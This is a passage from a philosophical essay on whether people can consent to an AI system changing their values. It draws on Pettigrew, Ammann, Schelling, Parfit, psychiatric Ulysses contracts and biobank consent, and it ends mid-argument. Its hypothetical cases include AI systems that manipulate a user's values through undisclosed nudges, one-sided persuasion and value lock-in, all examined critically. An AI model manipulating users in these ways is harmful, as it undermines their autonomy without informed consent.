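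With Pettigrew's weights, Ruth's change fails because her new life averages 4.5, while her present one averages 8. The company could pass only if her later self rated the new life above 23.

Some people have never decided how much weight to give their later selves. Pettigrew thinks the government may nudge them only if it has strong evidence that they would choose weights that favoured the nudge. Without that evidence, he argues, nudging is troubling because the government, a very powerful actor, would be shaping what its citizens want, as it would by putting party propaganda in schools. He doesn't object that people would lose autonomy in Dworkin's sense, since they may sincerely endorse their new goals.

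He mainly discusses governments, but suggests that the point may apply to any actor with great power over a person's life. An AI company has no police force and its users can leave, but it may have long private conversations with millions of people, which few governments do. An abstract in the Society for Applied Philosophy's *Abstracts SAP Annual Conference 2026* (2026) describes a related wrong called second-order domination, in which some groups have disproportionate influence over how people's preferences form. It draws a comparison with a kind monarch who stops her subjects from dominating each other but dominates them all herself. Approval does not answer this objection, because people successfully influenced by propaganda would also be grateful to the propagandist.

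### Judging how the change happened

If Ruth's opinion of the result can't settle whether the company wronged her, the way it changed her might. Nora Ammann takes this approach in a series of posts called *The Value Change Problem*. The argument has three premises:

1. Human values can change, as Ammann argues in *Premise one* (2023).
2. Some changes in values are legitimate and others are not.
3. AI systems can affect how people's values change, and will become better at it.

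Ammann concludes that people who design AI systems must make sure the systems don't cause illegitimate changes and don't prevent legitimate ones. A system that kept Ruth's values exactly as they were could also fail by this standard.

Most of the difficulty is in the second premise. Ammann judges legitimacy by procedure, much as political philosophers do when they ask whether a government came to power properly, whatever its policies. Ammann gives three examples of people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening carefully until he hears what a friend hears in the music. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it. Finley watches one jazz video after another because a recommendation system keeps suggesting them, and is obsessed within weeks.

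Daniel, Elsa and Finley might all be equally glad of the change, so neither the new value nor their approval of it distinguishes their cases. Ammann distinguishes them by how far each person directed the change and could slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up at any time. Elsa may have chosen her first meetings with the cult freely, but after that the cult exploited her psychology. Ammann finds Finley's case ambiguous because nobody forced Finley to watch the videos, but the system served a company's commercial interests and may have encouraged compulsive watching.

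Ruth seems closest to Finley. She made a more deliberate choice at the start, but she had no particular change in mind, and the AI system strongly influenced where the conversations went.

One reader of the posts thought the cult example made value change look more sinister than it usually is, since people absorb the values of almost any group they join and generally accept this. The same reader imagined a pill that pays $1 million and makes whoever takes it 1 per cent more like a mass murderer. Anyone who takes one will be a little more willing to take the next, so a careful person might first sign a legal agreement limiting what her later self may do. Her later self may then object to the agreement, a conflict her earlier self knowingly created.

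This is a serious problem for an account based on self-determination, because either the earlier or the later self could be the one who decides. If others enforce the agreement, the later self can't change course, but if they don't, the earlier self loses her only means of controlling the process. Ulysses contracts raise the same conflict in psychiatry. Ammann says the account is provisional and self-determination doesn't settle everything.

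Another reader compared some worthwhile changes to crossing a hanging bridge, where stopping halfway is dangerous. Perhaps such a change is acceptable if the person would endorse it both now and in an idealised future where she knew more. Ammann sees the appeal but is wary of relying on an idealised self, since there may be more than one and nobody knows what any of them would want. Ammann also accepts that a standard of legitimacy will rule out some good changes, such as pressing a button that made everyone peaceful. This limit seems reasonable, because whoever pressed the button would be deciding everyone's values for them.

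### Which preferences can support consent?

In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), which a philosophy journal accepted in May, Pettigrew asks which ways of forming a preference undermine consent based on it. He summarises his answer in a post of the same title on the Blog of the APA (2026).

In one of his cases, a woman offers you an ornament that you admired in her house. She always puts other people's wishes before her own, because her family punished her whenever she wanted something for herself. In another case, a patient agrees to a surgery that may cure him or kill him. Everyone from his teachers to the makers of television dramas has taught him that an unproductive life is worthless, and his illness will soon stop him working.

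Both people sincerely want what they agree to, and nothing is wrong with generosity or with valuing work. Pettigrew still thinks their consent is less than fully effective. You would do something wrong by taking the ornament, though less wrong than if she had never offered it. The fault must lie in how the preferences formed, and unjust social pressure helped form both.

Unjust pressure alone doesn't make later consent ineffective. Pettigrew describes Holt, who never wanted children but has one because society penalises childless people and Holt's partner keeps pushing. Looking after the child changes Holt's view of parenting, and games that once seemed dull and repetitive now seem a way of growing close. If Holt later agrees to have a second child, Pettigrew thinks this consent is fully effective, even though Holt would never have wanted one without the unjust pressure.

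He argues that these processes differ in how much freedom they leave a person to make up their own mind, and in what ways of thinking they give the person to do it with. The threat of punishment left the owner of the ornament little freedom. The patient was free to decide, but his society gave him no other way of thinking about the worth of a life. Holt had to pay attention to the child, but was free to decide what to make of it. Involuntary hypnosis is the extreme case, since it would leave a person no freedom to decide.

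Pettigrew's view is more permissive than the one in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (Enoch 2020), which treats preferences as less than fully autonomous if injustice helped to cause them. On Enoch's view, Holt's consent to a second child would be suspect. Pettigrew's verdict seems more plausible, because otherwise many people could never fully consent to anything connected with a life they had been pushed into and had come to love.

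Suppose the company offers Ruth another six months and she agrees at once. Pettigrew's distinctions are useful here too, though his cases involve unjust societies and families. If the AI system got Ruth to look closely at the lives of strangers and left her to draw her own conclusions, her new consent may be as good as Holt's. It would be less good if she had changed her views because the system was warm when she agreed with it and cool when she didn't, or gave her only one side of every question. The Hong Kong chatbot argued for one side and hid what it was doing, although its users could easily hear other views once they left the laboratory.

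Shifts in a person's attention are more worrying when someone else directs them. If the AI system tells Ruth a moving story about a stranger every evening and never asks about her parents, it may largely determine what she ends up valuing while leaving her free to judge everything it shows her. Holt's child also took up most of Holt's attention, but didn't choose what to show Holt in order to produce a particular result. If the AI system selects enough of what Ruth sees, a process that looks like Holt's becomes more like the patient's.

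Holt's case also suggests that later approval gives Holt authority over what happens next, including whether to have another child, but doesn't make it acceptable that Holt's partner applied the pressure. Likewise, if Ruth's new values formed in a way that left her enough room, nobody may change her back without her permission, and her gifts to strangers count as her own decisions. The company could still have wronged her in autumn. Ruth can forgive the company for that, but her forgiveness wouldn't mean it had done nothing wrong, because forgiveness requires a wrong to forgive.

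### Can anyone consent to influence that bypasses her reasoning?

So far the AI system has influenced Ruth mostly by talking to her and giving her things to think about. It could also influence her in ways that don't depend on her thinking at all, and she might agree to this beforehand.

Suppose Ted, before the pictures appear on the packets, asks a hypnotist to make cigarettes disgust him. Ruth uses a chatbot for recipes. Its maker wants people to care more about animals, so the chatbot always lists a meatless dish first, without telling users why. (Pettigrew cites experiments by Dana Carney and Mahzarin Banaji in which people tended to choose the first of two products they saw.) Neither method gives anyone a reason to change, but Ted asked to be hypnotized, while Ruth doesn't know that the order of the recipes is meant to influence her. She would not consent to this by accepting terms of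 use that never mention it.

The best argument that Ruth could agree to something like this starts with Ted. He has already thought about smoking and decided to stop, and more reasons won't help him. When he goes to the hypnotist, he uses his judgment to choose a method that doesn't rely on it, as people do when they agree to a general anaesthetic. Many people might want this kind of help. When Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any problem with self-control, 70 per cent said they did. If Ted's consent were invalid just because hypnosis bypasses reasoning, he would lose one way of getting what he has decided he wants, and so have less control over his own life.

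Nothing in Pettigrew's account counts against Ted either. Pettigrew's extreme case is *involuntary* hypnosis, which installs the preference, whereas Ted wanted to quit before the hypnosis began.

An AI also doesn't have to announce each nudge. Ruth might decide to eat less meat and tell the chatbot to steer her towards vegetables without mentioning it every time. This could be sensible because, as Pettigrew points out, people who notice a nudge sometimes resist it out of contrariness. Like someone who agrees to a surprise birthday outing, Ruth wouldn't know the details, but she would know what kind of thing she had agreed to and what it was for.

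On the other side, Enoch, in *How Nudging Upsets Autonomy*, finds a tension with autonomy in even the best cases of nudging. Parmer, in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, explains the related worry that nudging undermines a person's ability to reason well, which is part of guiding her own life. These are real drawbacks, but they don't show that consent is invalid. A patient's consent to anaesthetic still counts, even though she can't reason at all while she is under it.

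A better argument against consent is that people need their reasoning afterwards to check what happened to them. Once the anaesthetic wears off, the patient's judgment is as it was, so she can decide whether the surgeon did what she agreed to. If a chatbot argues Ruth out of favouring her family, she can go back over the argument a year later and perhaps find a flaw. If it changes her through the order of its lists, or by using a warmer tone whenever she mentions strangers, she has no argument to go back over. She will find that she cares about different things, and she won't be able to examine why she approves of the change.

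This argument has little force in Ted's case. Hypnosis changes his reaction to cigarettes, and he can judge the result by the same concern for his health that led him to ask for it. The argument has some force against Ruth's request about vegetables, because a habit of eating less meat may gradually change how she feels about animals. She could reduce the risk by asking the chatbot to keep a record of its nudges for her to read later. But if she told an AI system to change her deepest values by any means and in any direction, she would not know what the result would be or how to review it, and it is unclear what she would have authorised.

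Martin, who wants to be rid of his racism, falls somewhere between Ted and this last case. Suppose he asks an AI system to reduce his hatred without argument, by showing him pictures of the people he hates while playing music he loves. The system would be changing a value, which is more serious than changing a reaction to cigarettes, but he chose the direction himself and has his own reasons for it. His consent could be valid if he also knew the method and could later review what the system had done.

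Ted and Martin might both change their minds before the work is finished. If Ted asks for a cigarette halfway through his course of hypnosis, the hypnotist will have to decide whether to follow that request or his earlier one.

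## Can a person bind a later self in advance?

If Ted asks for a cigarette halfway through his hypnosis, the hypnotist can reasonably hold him to his earlier request. Ted went for help because he expected moments like this, and by next week he will probably be glad that nobody gave in. The case for letting an earlier decision override a later one is strongest when a person's judgment is temporarily clouded and she will soon return to her earlier view. Binding someone whose values have changed is harder to justify, because she may be thinking clearly and may never change back.

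### Ulysses and his crew

In the *Odyssey*, the Sirens lure sailors to their deaths by singing. Ulysses wants to hear the song and live, so he tells his crew to block their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begs them to let him go. He does beg, the crew sail on, and the spell wears off. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2026), Krzysztof Pelc says he often discusses with his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust.

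Ulysses is a fairly easy case because he has a settled wish to live, can predict when he will stop acting on it, has other people to hold him to it, and returns to it afterwards. The economist Thomas Schelling, drawing on Jon Elster's book *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979), found much the same pattern in dieting, drinking and getting up in the morning.

Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, distinguishes planning to frustrate a later wish from an ordinary change of mood. A traveller who knows she will want to watch a late film may book a hotel room with a television so that she can. Another traveller, who knows just as well that she will want to watch it, may ask for a room without a television to stop herself.

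Anyone who helps with such a plan has to side with one self against the other. Schelling's main example is Captain Ahab in an early film of *Moby Dick*. The whale has bitten off Ahab's leg, and three sailors hold him down while the ship's blacksmith sears the stump with a hot iron. Ahab begs them to stop even though he knows what may happen if the wound is left alone, but few people would say the sailors are wrong to keep holding him.

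Schelling first thought this was an easy case, because in Ahab's place he would have thanked the sailors afterwards. Then he began to wonder what his thanks would prove. If the other leg were also infected, he might take back his thanks so that the sailors wouldn't think he wanted it done again. He also noticed that he was judging Ahab's case while in no pain himself, just as he wrote about early rising only when he was awake.

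According to Schelling, Elster suggested treating the self who makes plans as the authentic one. The self who wants to quit smoking plans ahead, for example by throwing away the cigarettes and warning friends, while the self who wants to smoke thinks only about the next cigarette. This test works for Ted, but Ruth plans as carefully in spring as she did in autumn, and in spring she might set up monthly payments to a charity. Schelling suspects that both selves can be authentic, in which case a helper has to be fair to two selves who want opposite things.

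American law, as Schelling describes it, mostly does not let a person bind a later self. Someone who goes to a camp to lose weight cannot authorise the staff to keep her there when she asks to leave. She can make a binding contract with another person, but courts do not enforce a vow she makes to herself. Schelling thought this was a gap in the law and imagined filling it with voluntary house arrest and rewards for informers.

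Schelling also saw several dangers in binding a later self, and they matter more now that software could do the enforcing. The wrong self might make the commitment first. Circumstances might also change, as when someone who has sworn off tobacco learns that he is dying of something else and may as well smoke. Other people might push someone into a "voluntary" restriction. Schelling mentions a Los Angeles judge who offered a mother convicted of welfare fraud probation instead of six months in jail if she agreed to sterilisation.

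### When the change of mind is sincere

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, describes a case like that of Ulysses but without the Sirens. A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in a few years. He wants to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise to refuse, even if he asks her himself, and tells her to regard the man who asks as a "corrupted later self". By middle age he has lost his ideals, and he asks her to consent to revoking the document.

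The middle-aged man's judgment is not clouded. Parfit notes that most of us think someone of sound mind can always release others from a promise made to him, whatever the promise said. If a general orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order, and then orders a retreat, they should retreat. Parfit thinks the man's wife can consistently believe she is still bound only if she made her promise to the young man and regards the middle-aged man as someone else. Then nobody could release her, just as nobody could release her from a promise to a friend who had died.

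Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replies that if the middle-aged man is a different self, the young man had no right to give away his land. Parfit's view allows people to bind only themselves, so Parfit cannot treat the two men as separate selves when the husband asks for the land back but as one when he signs it away. The wife has also aged about twenty years, so she may not be the self who promised. Beck adds that if her young husband no longer exists, she may be his widow, in which case she has no say over the document.

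Beck's objection seems right, and it also applies to Ruth. If the woman she will be in spring is a stranger to her, she has no more right to decide that woman's values than her neighbour's. Korsgaard argues in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* that people have practical reasons to regard themselves as the same agent over time, whatever the metaphysics. That would give Ruth the right to make plans for the spring. But the woman who changes her mind in spring would also be Ruth, and people can normally revise their own plans.

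*Binding the Self* (2023) proposes a test that does not require treating the earlier and later selves as different people. An earlier instruction has authority over a later objection only if it better expresses the values the person still has when she objects. Ted still cares about his health while he is begging for a cigarette, so his instruction stands. The Russian no longer cares about socialism, so his wife may release the land.

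This is the most useful test for Ruth's case, but it gives someone's earlier instructions less authority the more completely her values change. A cult leader who converted a man thoroughly enough would therefore cancel any instruction the man had left with his family to come and get him. The test probably needs an exception for changes that somebody caused by wronging the person.

Courts have faced a version of the Russian's case. *Binding Future Selves* (Matsumura, 2014) describes a Massachusetts couple, A.Z. and B.Z., who had fertility treatment for years. The clinic's forms asked what should happen to any leftover embryos. The wife wrote that she should have them if the couple separated, and the husband signed. They later had twins and divorced. Four embryos were still frozen, and he objected to her using them. The court found no binding agreement, and added that it would not have enforced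 even a clear one that made someone a parent against his will.

Matsumura objects to the idea that the husband's later self needed protection from his earlier one. Both decisions were about whether to have children, so the subject's importance is no reason to prefer the later decision. Enforcing only people's latest wishes also disappoints those who relied on their earlier ones and makes it harder for anyone to commit to a future. The courts could answer that the later self is the one who would have to live as a father. This does favor the later decision, but it may not outweigh what he had agreed with his wife.

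Ruth's case is different, because a pact about her own values need not involve a promise to anyone. If she did promise her parents to pay for their care, they could hold her to it in spring, whatever she had come to think about family. They would be enforcing a promise about money, and she would remain free to think what she liked.

### Ulysses contracts in psychiatry

A psychiatric patient can use a Ulysses contract to ask for treatment she expects to refuse when the time comes. According to *Steering clear of Akrasia* (2023), a review of these contracts, the law in many places lets patients give up in advance their ability to object if they lose the capacity to decide for themselves.

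Standing and Lawlor (2019) argue in *Ulysses Contracts in Psychiatric Care* that this is often too late. They borrow a case from the philosopher Ryan Spellecy. Lucy, a professor of microbiology with schizophrenia, takes medication that works well and has few side effects. After a long time without symptoms, she decides she no longer needs it. She grows distrustful and then paranoid, disappears, and lives on the street until the police arrest her. After treatment she goes back to work, and eventually it all happens again.

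Patients like Lucy go through a stage between being well and relapsing, which Standing and Lawlor call spiralling. Their mood, personality or priorities begin to change, and prompt treatment may prevent the relapse. But many spiralling patients still pass the usual tests of competence, so doctors have to accept it if they refuse treatment. Standing and Lawlor want doctors to follow the contract at this stage, unless they find good evidence that the patient has genuinely changed her mind.

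They argue that competence comes in degrees, so Lucy may be competent enough to refuse treatment today but less competent than she was when she signed the contract. A doctor could compare her competence at the two times, or set a higher standard for a refusal that contradicts a careful contract. The contract is also more likely than her refusal to protect what she finds meaningful in life, such as her work and relationships.

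The restriction would also be short. If a man is about to cross a damaged bridge, a passer-by can hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows it is damaged. Standing and Lawlor imagine a crew who tell Ulysses that he can come back to the Sirens later, once he can no longer hear them. Similarly, Lucy could cancel her contract as soon as she was stable. They also argue that a doctor with a duty to look after Lucy neglects her by letting her relapse after she asked for help.

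Ulysses might pass a competence test. He could explain that he knows every earlier sailor died, that this doesn't prove the attempt hopeless, and that he can think of no better way to die. Standing and Lawlor think it would be extreme to insist that anyone who hears this must therefore release him. That seems right, but only because we know about the song. If we didn't, we would take him for a brave man with unusual priorities.

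*How to Justify Enforcing a Ulysses Contract* (Davis, 2008) defends overriding a patient's refusal even when she is competent. It argues that doctors should help her shape her circumstances as she wishes over time, since she will live with the results. They should not treat her past wishes as commands or simply give her what she wants at the moment. This makes good sense for Lucy, who spends most of her life wanting to stay well. The implications are less clear for the Russian, who wanted one thing for the first part of his life and will want another for the rest.

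To show how to recognise a genuine change of mind, Standing and Lawlor compare two versions of a patient called Jack. In one, he makes an appointment to cancel his contract and explains why. In the other, he says he has changed his mind only after the police have picked him up and a friend has reported that he stopped taking his medication. Doctors should consider whether he has reconsidered his plan rationally, not whether they like his conclusion.

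People who change their minds do not always update the contracts they wrote earlier. Standing and Lawlor would require regular reviews, a time limit on treatment and the involvement of a trusted third party. They would also let a patient write a contract only if she had relapsed before, and only for a treatment she had already tried and found effective, so that she would know fairly well what she was guarding against and what she was asking for.

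Many people with bipolar disorder like the idea. For *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) surveyed 932 of them through a British charity. They asked whether it was a good idea to let people have their care plans followed even if they no longer agreed with them during an episode of illness. Of those surveyed, 77 per cent were in favour, 10 per cent were against and 13 per cent were undecided.

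The researchers could analyse the reasons of 565 people. Of the 463 supporters in this group, 411 said illness distorts their thinking. One wrote that consenting to detention by staff "gives back the power to me". Supporters were also somewhat more likely than opponents to have been detained involuntarily (36 against 25 per cent), so inexperience doesn't explain their support. Of the 65 opponents, 26 said their thinking remains valid when they are ill. One reported enjoying being manic and getting a lot done, but doubted that any psychiatrist would believe this.

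These figures probably overstate support. Fewer than 6 per cent of those who received the survey completed it, and respondents were first told that some people think such a statement is a good idea. The question also did not mention forced treatment, and a care plan might ask for something else, such as treatment at home.

The answers also fit the law's usual approach better than they fit Standing and Lawlor's. Most respondents described becoming ill as a definite shift into a state in which they could not decide properly, and they wanted others to step in then. They were not clearly asking anyone to overrule them while they were competent. Some feared that they might change their minds while well and forget to update the plan, a case that neither version of Jack covers.

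### When the earlier self never comes back

Dementia separates two things that go together in Lucy's case, because it impairs judgment but the patient will not recover. Franklin-Hall (2024), in *Remaining True to Ourselves*, raises the question of how to choose for someone who has lost her grip on values that used to matter to her. Ronald Dworkin and Rebecca Dresser had given opposing answers in the 1990s. (Ronald Dworkin is not the Gerald Dworkin whom Pettigrew cites on autonomy.)

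In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease. She read mysteries without being able to follow them and painted much the same picture again and again, but she seemed extremely happy. Suppose that years earlier she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's, and that she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure.

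Dworkin thought that treating Margo would violate her autonomy. He argued that people have an interest in enjoying themselves, but also "critical interests" in what makes their lives good as a whole. Margo can still enjoy a sandwich, but she can no longer form a view about her life as a whole, so doctors can respect only the view she formed when she could.

Dresser had written about psychiatric contracts in 1982, and she replied to Dworkin in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She argued that many people have no overall view of how their lives should go. People who sign advance directives may know little about dementia, and they cannot change their instructions later if dementia turns out to be less terrible than they feared. The woman with dementia also has interests now, including an interest in continuing to enjoy her life.

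Dresser seems to have the better argument about a contented patient like Margo. Lucy's doctors can expect her to recover and judge what they did, but Margo never will, and she suffers all the harm if her earlier self misjudged the disease. Even Dworkin's argument would not justify letting an earlier Ruth control a later one. Dworkin favours the earlier self because the later self can no longer judge her life as a whole, but Ruth in spring judges hers with great confidence.

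### Two different pacts with an AI system

An AI system could hold a person to an earlier decision, as Ulysses's crew did. In *A Ulysses pact with artificial systems*, Gransche (2019) asks whether "Ulysses-pact technologies", which would hold people to their commitments when their willpower fails, would help people become more virtuous or would be a ruse to "drill predictable consumers". Much depends on the user's instructions, since Ruth could tell such a system either to preserve her values or to change them, and in both cases to ignore her later objections.

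Neither pact looks much like Lucy's contract:

| | Is judgment impaired? | Is the override temporary? | Does the earlier view return? | What would later thanks show? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucy, spiralling | Partly | Yes | Usually | That she agrees when well |
| Parfit's Russian | No | No | No | He is unlikely to give any |
| Margo | Severely | No | No | She cannot give any |
| Ruth asks to stay the same | Not obviously | Only if the pact ends | Not if she has really changed | Little, since the pact preserved the values behind them |
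| Ruth asks to be changed | Not obviously | Yes, but its effects may last | Probably not | Little, since the programme produced them |

### Asking to stay the same

Suppose Ruth never joins the programme. She has heard about people who did, so she tells the AI assistant that handles her letters, news and money to keep her devoted to her family. She instructs it to steer her away from arguments that family devotion is favouritism, refuse to help her give away her parents' savings, and ignore her if she asks it to stop. Two years later, after volunteering at a shelter, she asks it to stop.

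There is no reason to think that Ruth is less competent than she was when she gave the instruction, and if anything she knows more. She may have learned that her parents have plenty of money, or met people who need it far more than they do. She is like Schelling's smoker who finds out that he is dying, except that she has told her assistant not to listen. Her instruction could keep the assistant from acting on a good reason to change course, just as the wax that protected Ulysses's crew from the song would have kept them from hearing him warn of a fire on the ship.

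Ulysses's crew restrained only his body, but an assistant can also influence Ruth's mind, because it chooses much of what she reads. If it uses those choices to keep reinforcing her present values, they may become fixed, which is called value lock-in, and she may never want to make the request. She might be grateful for this all her life, but her gratitude would be no better evidence than that of someone whose values the system had changed.

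Silver's right not to have a transformative experience doesn't support this pact either, because when Ruth asks her assistant to stop, she no longer wants to stay as she is.

One argument for the pact is that Ruth may be facing something very like the Sirens. An AI system that can argue tirelessly, late at night and when she is lonely, might wear her down without giving her one good reason. She can foresee this, and people surely have the right to protect themselves from it. If she is allowed to install a filter against gambling adverts, it is hard to see why she should not be allowed to install one against this kind of persuasion.

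The defence works for a weaker pact. Ruth's assistant could wait a month before granting her request to cancel, and during that month she would stay away from the system that has been arguing with her. If she still wanted to cancel, she could then do so in the daytime, perhaps after talking to a friend. Schelling points out that legislatures similarly guard against rash decisions by requiring two readings of a bill. A month would be more than enough time for effects as brief as those Rahman and colleagues found to fade. It would also give Ruth the same opportunity as the Jack who makes an appointment.

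If she still wants to cancel after the month, the assistant should let her. Her earlier instruction has lost its authority under the test in *Binding the Self*, because it no longer expresses her values. The exception would be if someone had changed her values by deceiving or manipulating her, but another person would be a better judge of that than an assistant with orders to ignore her.

Ruth can also get much of what she wants without a pact about her values. If she worries about her parents' care, she can put the money in a trust. Her later self might resent the trust, as the Russian resented his document, but she would be free to argue against it and to care about whomever she liked.

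Enforcement is also difficult. Schelling noticed that nobody has much interest in enforcing another person's vow to do twenty push-ups before breakfast. An AI assistant could check every morning without needing such an interest. But if Ruth can open a different app, the pact hardly binds her. It binds her tightly only if she depends on one system for almost everything, which is also when it is most dangerous.

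The company that runs the assistant would also gain from the pact, because customers whose values never change are easy to predict and sell to. Her family could pressure her too. For example, her parents might make the pact a condition of her inheritance. One opponent in the bipolar survey described having a very controlling family and found the thought of a permanent commitment daunting.

### Asking to be changed despite one's protests

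Suppose Ruth does join the six-month programme, and the form includes an extra clause saying that if she asks to stop, the AI system will keep sending her messages and bringing the conversation back to what she owes strangers. In the fifth week, she says she doesn't like how she has started to think about her mother, and asks it to stop.

The crew ignore Ulysses for the sake of a man who wanted to live before the song began and will want to live when it is over. It is hard to say for whose sake the company would ignore Ruth. It can't be for Ruth as she was when she signed, because she would be horrified by the result, and the protest about her mother probably expresses her values better than the signature does. In the fifth week, Ruth wants to stop. The Ruth who will be grateful in spring does not exist yet, so she can hardly have authorised anyone to create her, and she may never exist if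 the company stops now.

The test in *Binding the Self* gives the same answer. Ruth still loves her mother in the fifth week, so her objection reflects the values she has, while the clause shows at most a willingness to let them go.

The safeguards for psychiatric patients do not help either. Standing and Lawlor would let Lucy commit herself only to a treatment she had already tried, but Ruth cannot have tried a transformative experience beforehand. When she gave up her right to stop, she would know less about what she was agreeing to than at any later point.

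The crew's promise to Ulysses that he can always come back later also counts against the clause. If the company stops in the fifth week, Ruth can start again in the tenth, but if it carries on, she may be unable to return to the values she had. A company that is unsure whether she means it should therefore stop and ask her again later.

The clause would be easier to defend if stopping halfway were dangerous. Schelling notes that a surgeon may be allowed to sedate a patient who would otherwise call off the operation partway through. But nobody has shown that people who stop a programme of moral conversation halfway end up worse off than those who finish it or never start.

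Perhaps Ruth knows that she runs away from any argument that threatens her loyalties, and wants someone to stop her. Schelling mentions a similar arrangement, in which a friend pushes a would-be skydiver out of the plane because she can't make herself jump. This could justify holding Ruth to one difficult conversation. But the skydiver knows roughly what she has asked for, and the push lasts a second. Ruth's wish to be more open-minded doesn't specify how far the company should push her, and after several months of pushing she may judge that by standards the company has given her.

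Martin, who wants to be rid of his hatred, has a better claim to such a pact. Suppose he has tried to leave the racist movement twice before. Both times, an old friend rang, and Martin got angry, decided that everyone outside the movement was lying to him, and went back for a few months until he was sick of it again. He expects this to happen again during his conversations with the AI system, so he asks it not to give up on him when it does.

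Martin's case shares most of the features that make Ulysses's case easy. He has a settled wish, he can describe the lapse in advance, and, judging by his past behavior, he will return to his wish afterwards. Schelling also lists anger among the states that are reasons to discount what someone says. Even while Martin is shouting at the system, he probably still wants his daughter back, so his earlier instruction may express his values better than his protest does.

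This supports a modest pact. The system could ask Martin to wait a day before quitting, show him what he wrote when he signed up, and contact the counsellor he has chosen. If he still wants to quit the next morning, the system should stop. Anything stronger would require confidence that he is having a lapse and has not changed his mind. Even psychiatrists who have known their patients for years find that hard to judge, and no one has tested whether an AI system can do it.

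Someone also has to check what Martin is protesting about. When Schelling imagined contracts that would let others lock a person up, he wanted an inspector to find out why the person was screaming. If Martin says his old friends were right all along, he may be having the lapse he predicted. If he says the system is teaching him to despise the town he grew up in, he is reporting something he never agreed to, and the pact gives nobody a reason to ignore him. Even with this safeguard, Martin would be signing once for dozens of conversations he has not yet had.

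## Can one standing permission cover many small changes?

One permission can cover hundreds of conversations if they stay within what the person had in mind when she gave it. But the conversations may change what she has in mind, so she can approve every small step and still end up with values she would have refused at the start.

Few people will join a programme like Ruth's, with a form to sign and an end date, but many more use an assistant that remembers what they tell it. Suppose Ruth has one instead. In January she types "help me become a better person", and the assistant saves this as a standing instruction. As it continues to help her with emails, shopping and family quarrels, it occasionally includes some moral guidance.

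The instruction leaves almost everything to the assistant, including what "better" means. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes two ways this can go wrong. An assistant that serves whatever its user says she wants will reinforce her passing impulses, while one that tries to work out her "true" values may impose its own interpretation on what she does. In *AI and My Values*, 20 people texted a chatbot for a month, and an AI then predicted their answers to a questionnaire about values. The predictions were moderately accurate overall but overestimated how much people cared about directing their own lives and underestimated how much they cared about tradition. An assistant with that bias might mistake Ruth's devotion to her parents for a habit she would like to outgrow. Ruth might also believe this interpretation, since 13 of the 20 participants left the study convinced that AI can understand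 human values.

### Where standing permission works

People often give open-ended permission. Someone who hires a running coach doesn't approve each session, and someone who takes instruction before joining a church doesn't approve each lesson. But the coach can tell her client what to do only in matters that affect training, such as when to get up. The priest may discuss broader matters, such as marriage, but everyone knows which church he belongs to and roughly where his lessons lead. In both cases, the person can quit if they no longer want to continue.

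Medical researchers have had to write such limits down, because biobanks store people's blood and health records for studies nobody has thought of yet. Asking every donor about every study is slow and expensive, so many biobanks use broad consent, which *Evaluating models of consent in changing health research environments* defines as agreement to future studies whose details are unknown. Donors hear about the general aims, the guidelines researchers must follow and the risks the studies share. *Enabling Demonstrated Consent for Biobanking with Blockchain and Generative AI* describes a narrower version, tiered consent, in which a donor might allow all future cancer research but nothing else.

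In *Dynamic consent*, Bruns and Winkler (2024) defend broad consent, provided that donors can withdraw at any time, researchers ask again if a new study falls outside the original terms, and someone reviews the research. Without these checks, researchers could exploit donors' ignorance of the details to get permission for studies the donors would have refused. In a German survey of cancer patients they cite, most preferred broad consent, and consent to each study was the least accepted option.

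Broad consent can still be too vague. Another paper called *Dynamic Consent* reports that in 2013 the Swedish Data Inspection Board temporarily suspended LifeGene, a biobank that had already recruited many participants, because it thought the consent described the research too loosely to satisfy forthcoming rules. Ruth's instruction to her assistant is much vaguer than the consent LifeGene used.

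The main alternative is dynamic consent, which lets donors keep making choices over time. They use a website to consent to new studies, change their existing permissions or pause their involvement, as *Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research* explains. But people get tired of being asked, and *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* warns that consent loses what made it valid once it becomes routine. Bruns and Winkler imagine a donor called Melvin who turns down a study on a whim, or because he pressed the wrong button. They don't think respect for his autonomy requires researchers to act on every such click. If Ruth's assistant asked for her approval every month, some of her approvals would probably be no better considered than Melvin's refusal.

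A more important difference is that a biobank uses a donor's blood without changing her values. When it writes to her in June about a new study, she can compare the study with what she wanted in January, because she still wants much the same things. Renewing and withdrawing consent both depend on that stability, but Ruth's assistant may have changed the standards she would use to decide between them.

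### Twelve small steps

Suppose the assistant does ask Ruth every month. For simplicity, we can rate the priority she gives her family over strangers from 1 (none) to 9 (far ahead). In January she is at 8. She would like to be more generous, but she would refuse any outcome below 6. Each month the assistant proposes a shift to half a point lower than her current view, and she agrees. After twelve approvals she is at 8 − 12 × 0.5 = 2.

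She passes her limit in the fifth month, when she moves from 6 to 5.5. One might expect her to refuse at that point. But her limit is part of her outlook, so it may have moved too. This is what happens if she will always accept up to two points of change from her current view:

| Approvals so far | Her view | The lowest outcome she would now accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 2 |
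| 12 | 2 | 1, the bottom of the scale |

Each view in the table is just acceptable to the Ruth of the row above and unacceptable to any earlier Ruth.

The closest published parallel is *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, the source of the pill that makes people slightly more murderous. Gandhi is willing to take five of these pills because he would still be 95 per cent as reluctant to kill as before. But he would then decide about a sixth pill with his changed values, and would be comfortable going down to 90 per cent.

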